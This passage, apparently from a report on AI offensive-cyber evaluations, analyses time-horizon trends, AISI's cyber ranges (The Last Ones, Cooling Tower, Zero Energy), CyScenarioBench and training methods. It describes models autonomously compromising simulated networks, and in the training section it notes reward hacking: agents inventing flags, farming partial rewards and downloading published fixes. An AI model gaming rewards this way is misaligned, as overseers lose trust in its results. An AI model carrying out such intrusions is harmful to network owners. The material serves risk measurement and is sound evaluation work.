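| AISI, 2025 and 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 8 months, then 4.7 since late 2024 | About 2 hours at 80%, with 2.5 million tokens (July 2026) |
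| METR, through early 2026 | Mainly software, with some hacking | 4.2 months since late 2024, by AISI's calculation | About 12 hours at 50% (Opus 4.6) |

The agreement between AISI and METR is only partly independent confirmation, because METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the candidate tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are either hacking puzzles or machine-learning engineering. It argues that a developer who knows this could easily raise a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks. The two series therefore measure some of the same skills, and may also reflect some of the same training effort by developers.

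### How much depends on the method

The biggest problem arises when models solve nearly every task, because a logistic fit needs some failures to estimate a horizon. If a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the data at least as well as a shorter one, so the estimate has no upper limit. AISI found that without its token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons.

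The token cap solves this by making agents fail, mainly on the longest tasks. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so they run out first on long tasks. Some of the agents that failed might have succeeded with more tokens. The cap keeps the comparison between models fair, but the resulting horizon measures what a model can do with a small token budget.

For the July estimate at 50 million tokens, AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme estimates. The 14-hour result is still longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it is best read as an extrapolation. It also depends partly on how strong a penalty AISI chose.

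Only six tasks in the May suite take an expert eight hours or more, so even a perfect score on them is weak evidence about long tasks in general. If they were a random sample, solving all six would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%, well below the 80% that AISI's horizon requires. Adding a few more long tasks could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

METR is also running short of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The size of AISI's April jump is similarly uncertain, but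 there is little doubt that a jump occurred, because the new models solved long tasks within a cap that AISI applied to every model.

The expert times are another source of error. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. If every time were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too high by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would change it. Suppose a horizon appears to rise from 16 to 128 minutes, which is three doublings, but experts need only half the estimated time for the longer tasks. The horizon actually rose to 64 minutes, which is two doublings, so the true doubling time is 50% longer than it appears.

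*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors affect METR's software series. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

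More fundamentally, a doubling may not represent the same amount of progress at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Tasks barely became harder for the models as that time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

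If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the acceleration it measured could be an illusion, because a model with a horizon of 16 minutes is in the middle of that stretch. But this can't easily explain the results of the April 2026 models, whose horizons were well past 30 minutes. Fithian's analysis implies that each further doubling is harder in that range.

The doubling time in AISI's trend stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out. Progress on individual tasks is much less consistent. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so an operator who switches to a model with a longer horizon may find that it fails at something the old one could do.

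### From isolated tasks to a long intrusion

An intrusion that would take an expert 19 hours can be much harder for a model than a single 19-hour task, because the model may have to succeed at many separate steps. The model from the worked example has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, and its fitted curve gives it a 17% chance of finishing a single 19-hour task. If the 19 hours instead consist of 32 steps of 36 minutes each, and the model gets one independent attempt at each step, its chance of finishing is $0.8^{32}$, which is less than 0.1% and about 200 times lower than its chance on the single task.

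Real agents can retry, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An agent that finishes 60% of the time must get through each step about 98.4% of the time on average, counting retries. Horizon tests are bad at measuring reliability at that level. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

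Retrying is also easier in a test than in a real network. When AISI ran its CTF tasks with large budgets, it told the model whether it had solved the task (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). An agent that invented a flag would learn at once that it was wrong and could keep trying. A real intruder gets some feedback, since a false password doesn't work, but nobody confirms that a stolen file is the right one or that a quiet network is unwatched. Mistakes in a real network can also leave traces or break something the agent needs later.

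Skill on isolated tasks also doesn't carry over fully to long attacks. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but on the 32-step attack it kept pace only up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of progress whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Evidence from outside hacking also suggests caution. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and has found that agents do worse on messier work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's 2025 results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of current ability, but the difference between clean and messy tasks remains.

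In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks a program can check, but models remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. OpenAI likewise reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

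METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This kind of judgement is improving too, although skill at designing evaluations is only weak evidence of skill at deciding when to abandon a line of attack or which systems to leave alone.

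## Attacks on whole simulated networks

Cyber ranges test an agent's memory and its ability to chain steps together, which self-contained puzzles do not test. In March 2026 no model had completed either of AISI's two ranges. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a new, harder range in all 23 runs that a technical fault did not interrupt.

### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak security. The agent starts inside the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. The designers planted a route for the agent to find, and its 32 steps cross many machines and several network segments. Because they know the route, they can count the steps an agent finished and score even a run that stops halfway.

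In the April test, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. The comparison is fair because AISI gave both models ten runs with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Comparisons with older models are less reliable. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's coding models had only five runs each at that limit, and AISI stopped Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at 10 million tokens, a tenth of Mythos Preview's limit.

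Mythos Preview's runs were uneven, which the averages don't show. Three of the ten covered all 32 steps, accounting for 96 of the roughly 220 steps the model completed in total. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. The inconsistency on the March list was still easy to see in April.

Within weeks, GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview also completed the range. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), or 3 of 10 according to AISI's figures from May. The later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The last column of the table gives the true completion rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

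| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

It is tempting to conclude that the later version of Mythos Preview was twice as reliable as the earlier one. Fisher's exact test shows how weak the evidence for that is. The two versions had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, those 9 successes would have fallen between the two groups of ten at random, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 is

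$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}} = \frac{62{,}120}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The later version may well be better, but AISI would need more than 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. The change in GPT-5.5's score from 2 to 3 is too small to support any conclusion.

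Even Mythos Preview's first result, 3 completions in 10 attempts, is not statistically distinguishable from Opus 4.6's 0 in 10 (p = 0.21 by the same test). The later version's 6 in 10 is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.01). Still, one complete run is enough to show that a model can carry out an attack.

### Cooling Tower and other industrial tests

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the industrial control systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI warned against reading too much into this, because the model had got stuck in the range's IT sections, so its failure was only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

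The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions of the same product. TheIT results from The Last Ones are too thin to establish this by themselves, but the later version did better on both ranges.

Newer models have gone further in a different laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios in Booz Allen's isolated industrial lab. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

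Booz Allen used its own lab, so its result can't be directly compared with AISI's, and some of the improvement may come from easier scenarios. Still, the March finding that models had only begun to make consistent progress on industrial targets no longer applies to the best models.

Booz Allen also scores models on complete attacks against ordinary networks in its Cyber Weapon Index. It found that one leading model could complete all seven stages of an intrusion on a real network without help. After testing newer models, Booz Allen had to revise the ranking in an addendum to the same report.

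### CyScenarioBench

AISI had only two ranges in the spring of 2026, so a model that happened to suit one of them could look better than it was. Irregular's CyScenarioBench reduces this risk by testing models in more situations. Irregular studies real incidents, extracts the decisions the attackers faced, and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram that shows the routes to a goal and what must be true before an attacker can take each step. It then builds a new environment around the tree and keeps that environment private.

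Besides machines, some environments include simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be deceived, or recordings of meetings from which the agent has to extract a login. Irregular also installs monitoring tools that react to what the agent does. These features test whether an agent can maintain a coherent plan while it learns about its surroundings.

The benchmark measures the share of attempts in which the model completes the whole scenario, with no partial credit. The wiki jc-aiwiki lists the scores that Epoch AI had collected by June 2026, and Irregular has since published results for two newer OpenAI models.

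| Model | Share of attempts completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 | 0% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

OpenAI's models went from never completing a scenario to completing most attempts, but they improved unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point higher than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra then more than doubled the score, from 27% to 59%. This last comparison is the most reliable in the table because Irregular tested the two models side by side. Older scores could not be exactly comparable if Irregular has changed the scenarios since then.

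GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, but its average completion rate across all ten was 59%. Assuming the same number of attempts at each scenario, it succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine, so it failed about one in three attempts at scenarios it could complete. These results separate inconsistency from inability more clearly than most published scores do, and they show that one of the strongest models of autumn 2026 was still quite inconsistent.

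Irregular's method for rating scenarios, SOLVE+, gives some idea of how much difficulty comes from putting steps together. Raters score each step from 0 to 10 by how hard it would be for a person. If a scenario has $n$ steps with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and $o$ is a separate score for planning and coordination, the difficulty of the whole is

$$S = \frac{o}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

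The exponentials give the hardest steps the most weight, and the subtraction means that a step with no difficulty adds nothing. Ten steps that each score 3.0, a level a newcomer could manage, combine to about 5.3 before any points for planning. A score of 5.3 calls for an experienced researcher.

Irregular applied the method to a ten-step operation modelled on APT29, a group that many governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole operation scored 5.4, including 0.8 for planning. The scale can't predict where an agent will fail, because it rests on judgements about people and its divisor of 5 is only Irregular's current best estimate. But it does show why a model could do well on puzzles for a year before completing its first attack on a whole network.

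### How AISI built Zero Energy

The Last Ones had a weakness as a test of real attacks, because its designers had built in a route that a patient agent would eventually find. AISI's next range had no built-in route. According to AISI's technical report on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit a path through the network that the designers had not intended.

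The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company doing commercially sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The designers also used threat modelling, listing the ways an attacker might get in and designing against each. The work took five months.

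The company's accounts and computers are split among three installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network, which cover the corporate side, management and research. Each is a separate forest, a self-contained unit with its own administrators, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run endpoint protection to block malicious activity automatically.

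Each model started on a machine with standard penetration-testing tools and network access, but no login for the company's systems. AISI told it only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. To prove it had succeeded, the model had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of that domain's built-in administrator.

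### What the models did in Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to success |
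|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |

An unbroken series of successes pins down the success rate much better than 3 of 10 does. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, it succeeds 12 times in a row with probability $p^{12}$. At the usual two-sided 95% confidence level, the lower limit is the value of $p$ at which such a series would have only a 2.5% chance:

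$$p^{12} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.74$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is therefore probably above 74%. GPT-6 Astra's is probably above about 72%, or 62% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is also very unlikely to be luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three of 14 runs, and the other model were equally good, the probability that all three failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's by chance would be 1 in 364.

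The limit of 74% applies only to Zero Energy. All twelve runs attacked that one network, with the same layout and flaws each time, so they sample only one hardened network. A model that can find the way in once may find it on every run, but may still consistently fail on a network whose flaws are elsewhere.

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median run took almost three times as long, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. Some reports compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The right comparison would be with the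 time a team of human attackers would need, which the five-month figure does not estimate.

The models also got in through what AISI called "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how a service behaved, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they had learned on different systems. When a tool did not work or did not exist, they repaired it or wrote their own. The work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

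When a model failed in The Last Ones, it was usually unclear whether it lacked a skill or had lost its way on an attack path that was known to exist. In Zero Energy, nobody could be sure that a path existed until a model found one. An agent there has to judge how long to pursue an idea that may lead nowhere, and Deng and colleagues found that earlier penetration-testing agents lacked this judgement. The 23 successful runs in a row would be very hard to explain if the agent had none of it.

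### What made the range easier than a real target

A router misconfigured by mistake in the test setup let the models reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage the company's accounts) without first taking over an outward-facing machine. They still had no logins, but AISI concluded that they had effectively started with a foothold in the network.

The error weakens any claim that the models broke in from outside. It affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because the agent starts inside that network too. But it means that neither range has tested a complete intrusion from the internet. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, to measure the two stages separately. Real companies also misconfigure routers, and an unintended opening is arguably more realistic than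 a planted one, though AISI had meant to test a network without this one.

AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on its virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Attackers often depend on stolen login secrets to move through a network, so this may have opened routes that a well-run company would have closed. The machines had no security updates from September 2026 onward, so they were still exposed to any flaw that vendors had fixed in the two months or so before the November test.

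The effects of other differences are harder to judge. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a company over the years. A larger network with cloud services, real users and old systems would give an attacker more to sort through but also more ways in, so an agent might take longer to break in but still find it easier.

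The network had automatic endpoint protection, which The Last Ones lacked, but no person or AI investigated alerts or removed the agent. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, rather than what a member of the public could get from them. The agent only had to recover an administrator's password hash, not steal research or stay in the network unnoticed for weeks.

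AISI also cautioned that its results may understate what the agents can do, because it did not look for the best scaffold, try a larger budget or let a skilled person steer the agent. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The gap between it and GPT-6 Astra is real, but the failure does not show that the older model is incapable of the task.

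AISI and Irregular probably mean different things by "hardened". GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network every time, but Irregular reported that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Many of Irregular's targets are individual products. In one case the model found a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines such code. On an ordinary installation, the model would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

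A network gives an attacker more options than a single product because it consists of many products, accounts and settings, and only one combination has to work. Zero Energy also lacked some of the protections of a fully hardened Windows network. Both results can therefore be correct: by autumn 2026 the best models could defeat a carefully designed network, at least with a few protections missing, but still failed against the best-protected single products.

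### The weaknesses on the March list

Difficulty chaining steps together has shrunk the most. Opus 4.6 never finished an attack on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planted route. Nine months after that model's release, AISI reported 23 successes in 23 completed runs on Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted route. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is, so results from the two ranges don't form a single scale. But the newer model did better within each series of tests. Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on both CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy.

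Newer models have become more consistent in some settings but not in others. GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run of Zero Energy, but it failed about a third of its attempts at CyScenarioBench scenarios that it was able to solve. One likely reason is that AISI let the model work on Zero Energy for a median of 42.6 hours, long enough to recover from many mistakes. Another is that CyScenarioBench contains simulated employees and monitoring tools, and a mistake with either, such as making an employee suspicious, may be impossible to undo.

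Even in Zero Energy, where the runs all ended the same way, their times varied. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took about a third of its median time, so some runs evidently found a good route much sooner than others. This variation matters to a defender who hopes to catch an intruder within a day, because it affects how many attacks finish before anyone looks.

The results are also evidence on whether gaps in specialist knowledge are closing. The Astra models had to apply cryptography, a weak subject in the March tests, to systems that nobody had prepared as a puzzle. This is better evidence than a high score on cryptography tasks, where the agent knows which subject it needs.

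The evidence on lost context and loops is indirect. As with the eight-hour puzzles, an agent that kept losing its place could hardly complete a 15-hour attack on a network of three separate forests, but an agent that did complete it could still have wasted much of that time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time, perhaps because it abandoned dead ends sooner or because OpenAI's computers ran it faster. CyScenarioBench records context drift, wrong branches and dead-end plans, and those records would settle the matter, but Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra gives success rates and not how often each failure occurred. Irregular has also acknowledged that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

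The ranges have added almost no evidence about the remaining weaknesses. An agent in Zero Energy could report a false finding halfway through and still succeed, as long as the final password hash was correct. Endpoint protection may have forced the models to avoid some kinds of noise, but nobody was reading the alerts, so they had no reason to be quiet. AISI also kept internet access off throughout, so an agent that misjudged its scope could not reach systems outside the range.

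## Reasoning training and computing power spent per attempt

The range results show that newer agents stall less often, but they don't show why. Newer models tend to have more reasoning training, and evaluators have raised token budgets over the same period. It matters which of these caused the improvement, because training helps everyone who uses a model, whereas an attacker has to pay for extra tokens on every run.

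### How training could teach an agent to recover

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned the most reward. Hacking suits this method because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. In a simple version, the model makes $G$ attempts at one task, attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and training weights each attempt by how far it beat the group's average:

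$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is −0.5, and subtracting it gives each success a weight of 1.5 and each failure a weight of −0.5. A successful attempt may include a wrong turn and the moment the model noticed it and went back. Training reinforces that moment along with everything else in the attempt, although nobody labelled it as good.

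If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes discarding such groups, as well as groups in which every attempt succeeds. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on skills a model already shows occasionally, and is a poor way to teach it knowledge it lacks.

Developers can also train a model to imitate successful runs, often those of a stronger model. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then sees only the situations in those runs during training, but its own mistakes soon lead it into others. Reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering from its own mistakes.

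### Reasoning switched on and off

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 in five penetration-testing scaffolds, with lengthy reasoning before acting turned on and off. On 104 web-hacking puzzles, reasoning raised the score in all 15 combinations, by about 7.5 percentage points on average. On a test network of five machines, it led to one extra compromised machine in seven combinations and none in the other eight. Changing the scaffold made a larger difference than turning on reasoning in both tests.

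A test with five machines is too coarse to show much about whether reasoning helps most on the network, where planning matters more. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning *training*, because turning reasoning on or off changes how long the model thinks but not its parameters. A model that has learned to recover from errors may keep some of that skill with reasoning off. Long reasoning also uses more tokens, so the comparison is partly a test of inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task.

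*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved 11 puzzles that GPT-4-Turbo had failed in the same scaffold. The researchers gave o1-preview only the puzzles that GPT-4-Turbo had failed, so some of the gain may come from having another try.

### Models trained on hacking tasks

Normann and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3 4B, to gain administrator rights on Linux machines where it already had an ordinary account. They tested it on 12 scenarios with ten runs each, and kept the passwords, file paths and vulnerable programs of those scenarios out of the training data.

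| Model | Runs that succeeded within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 49 of 120 (40.8%) |
| After imitating a stronger model | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 112 of 120 (93.3%) |
| Opus 4.7, without this training | 120 of 120 (100%) |

Imitation training produced most of the gain, but the 17 additional successes from reinforcement learning are more informative about persistence. Eleven of them came from two scenarios in which the imitation-trained model had often run out of rounds. In one it tested too few passwords, and in the other it did not finish a multi-step attack in time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved both scenarios on every run.

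Students also did better when they imitated a teacher that had worked without seeing the solution (73% against 65% on a separate set of new scenarios). Normann and colleagues think this is because such a teacher has to explore and recover from mistakes, and the student learns from examples of this.

All eight remaining failures were on one scenario, breaking out of a container, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training. The agent spotted the opening but used up its rounds repeating actions that had not worked, so training had not given it a general ability to escape from loops. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, solved this scenario on all ten runs without the special training, which suggests that the small model mainly lacked knowledge.

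Too much reinforcement learning also made agents less successful on new scenarios, even though their success on the training scenarios stayed high. The largest drop, from 90% to 75%, came when the researchers added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar exploits before seeing any evidence that they would work. This habit could also make an agent easier to detect on a monitored network.

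*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from a simpler method, training models only to imitate 486 successful CTF runs by other models. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 22.0% of tasks across three public benchmarks to 31.9%. On Cybench, the hardest of the three by level of competition, it went from 5% to 17.5%. A rival method used 9,464 synthetic runs, almost twenty times as many, and reached 33.4%, only 1.5 points higher.

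*Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning slightly beat GPT-5 at planning attacks on puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The training helped most in reasoning-heavy subjects such as reverse engineering, which was on the March list of weak spots.

Scores on public puzzles can also rise because a model has memorised the puzzles. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison with live competitions that found 71 cases of memorisation. Removing them lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points. Normann et al. and Zhuo et al. removed material that overlapped with their tests, so memorisation is less likely to explain their gains.

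### What the reward leaves out

A model learns whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a reward of 1.0 for the correct flag and smaller rewards for a well-formatted answer (0.1), a valid tool call (0.2) and code that ran without errors (0.5). An attempt that got everything right except the flag could collect 0.8 out of a possible 1.8. On hard puzzles, models collected the easy rewards and stopped trying to find the flag. The researchers then added penalties, including one for invented flags. Developers can therefore train directly against invented findings, at least where a program can check the answer.

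*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticises the CTF-Dojo method for checking only that an agent found the flag, and not how, before using its run as training material. If the agent cheated, the next model trained on that run learns to cheat.

In Xiaomi's software tasks, models downloaded published fixes instead of repairing the program themselves. Xiaomi had another agent look for such shortcuts, closed the ones the agent found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. It still audited runs throughout training, because a model can discover new shortcuts as it improves.

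For hacking, Xiaomi trained its models to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed cases. A crash earned the reward only if it had the right type and location, since complex programs can crash in dozens of unrelated ways. The models' scores on Xiaomi's own cyber benchmark rose steadily during reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that the method still works on very large models, although Xiaomi designed both the training tasks and the test.

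### Larger token budgets

The scaffold sends the record back to the model at every turn, and it counts towards the token budget each time. With a record of 100,000 tokens, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows in its time-horizon tests last about 25 turns. The 50 million it allows on harder puzzles last about 500 turns, and the 100 million it allows on its first two ranges last about 1,000.

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to allow so much computing power per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, many models levelled off early because they struggled to keep track of their state, recover from failures and plan far ahead. AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns on their private tasks. Both groups improved, but the newer models, from November 2025,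 gained more and could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

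A simple model shows why the shape of this curve bears on loops and lost context. Divide a run into stretches of equal length. In each stretch, an agent that is still making progress solves the task with probability $s$ or gets stuck for good with probability $q$, either because it has started to loop or because it has lost information it needs. Its chance of success within $n$ stretches is

$$P(n) = \frac{s}{s+q}\left(1-(1-s-q)^n\right)$$

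Take two agents that are equally good at finding the answer, with $s$ = 5%, but get stuck at different rates.

| Chance of getting stuck in each stretch | Success within 5 stretches | Within 20 stretches | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 22% | 55% | 71% |

The gap between the agents is small on a small budget but widens greatly on a large one. AISI found a similar pattern between older and newer models. In its later tests, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so evaluators using smaller budgets would have missed that any model could finish it.

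An agent that succeeds after hundreds of turns was evidently not stopped by looping or forgetting, but other runs may have got stuck while the average kept rising. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success eventually rises as the budget grows. They explain that extra turns then mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or taken a fruitless path.

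### More tasks solved, and more consistently

Average CTF scores don't show how consistent a model is, so McFadyen and colleagues looked at repeated attempts on each of 71 AISI tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts, and measured reliability as the share of successful attempts on those tasks.

Newer models improved on both measures, and their reliability rose most on the harder tasks. They also needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. All the models had the same 50-million-token limit, so larger budgets can't explain the difference. These results are stronger evidence that inconsistency is fading than a rise in the average score would be, although the ten models span only April 2025 to April 2026.

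All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on these CTF tasks, so older models do not always stop improving early. On The Last Ones, however, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off within the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The later version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing most of the attack on average.

The scaffold is partly responsible for how well agents handle long runs. When the record grows too long, the scaffold has the model summarise the earlier turns and replaces them with the summary, a technique called compaction. AISI says it cannot measure exactly how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. But older models had the same kind of scaffold and gained less, so newer models must be better at using it.

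Larger token budgets don't always help. On a software-engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues raised an already large budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens and gained only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. An agent usually has no similar way to check whether a defender has noticed it, so there is less reason to expect larger budgets to improve stealth.

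Extra tokens are also an inefficient substitute for better training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. In its data, models from every period levelled off at some inference budget, and models with more training compute scored higher at any budget.

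### The Princeton study

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker with very little money could do with an existing open-weight model. The computing budget was eight hours on one H100, an advanced AI chip, which cost under $36. The agent initially solved 58% of 36 beginner-level CTF tasks in a single attempt.

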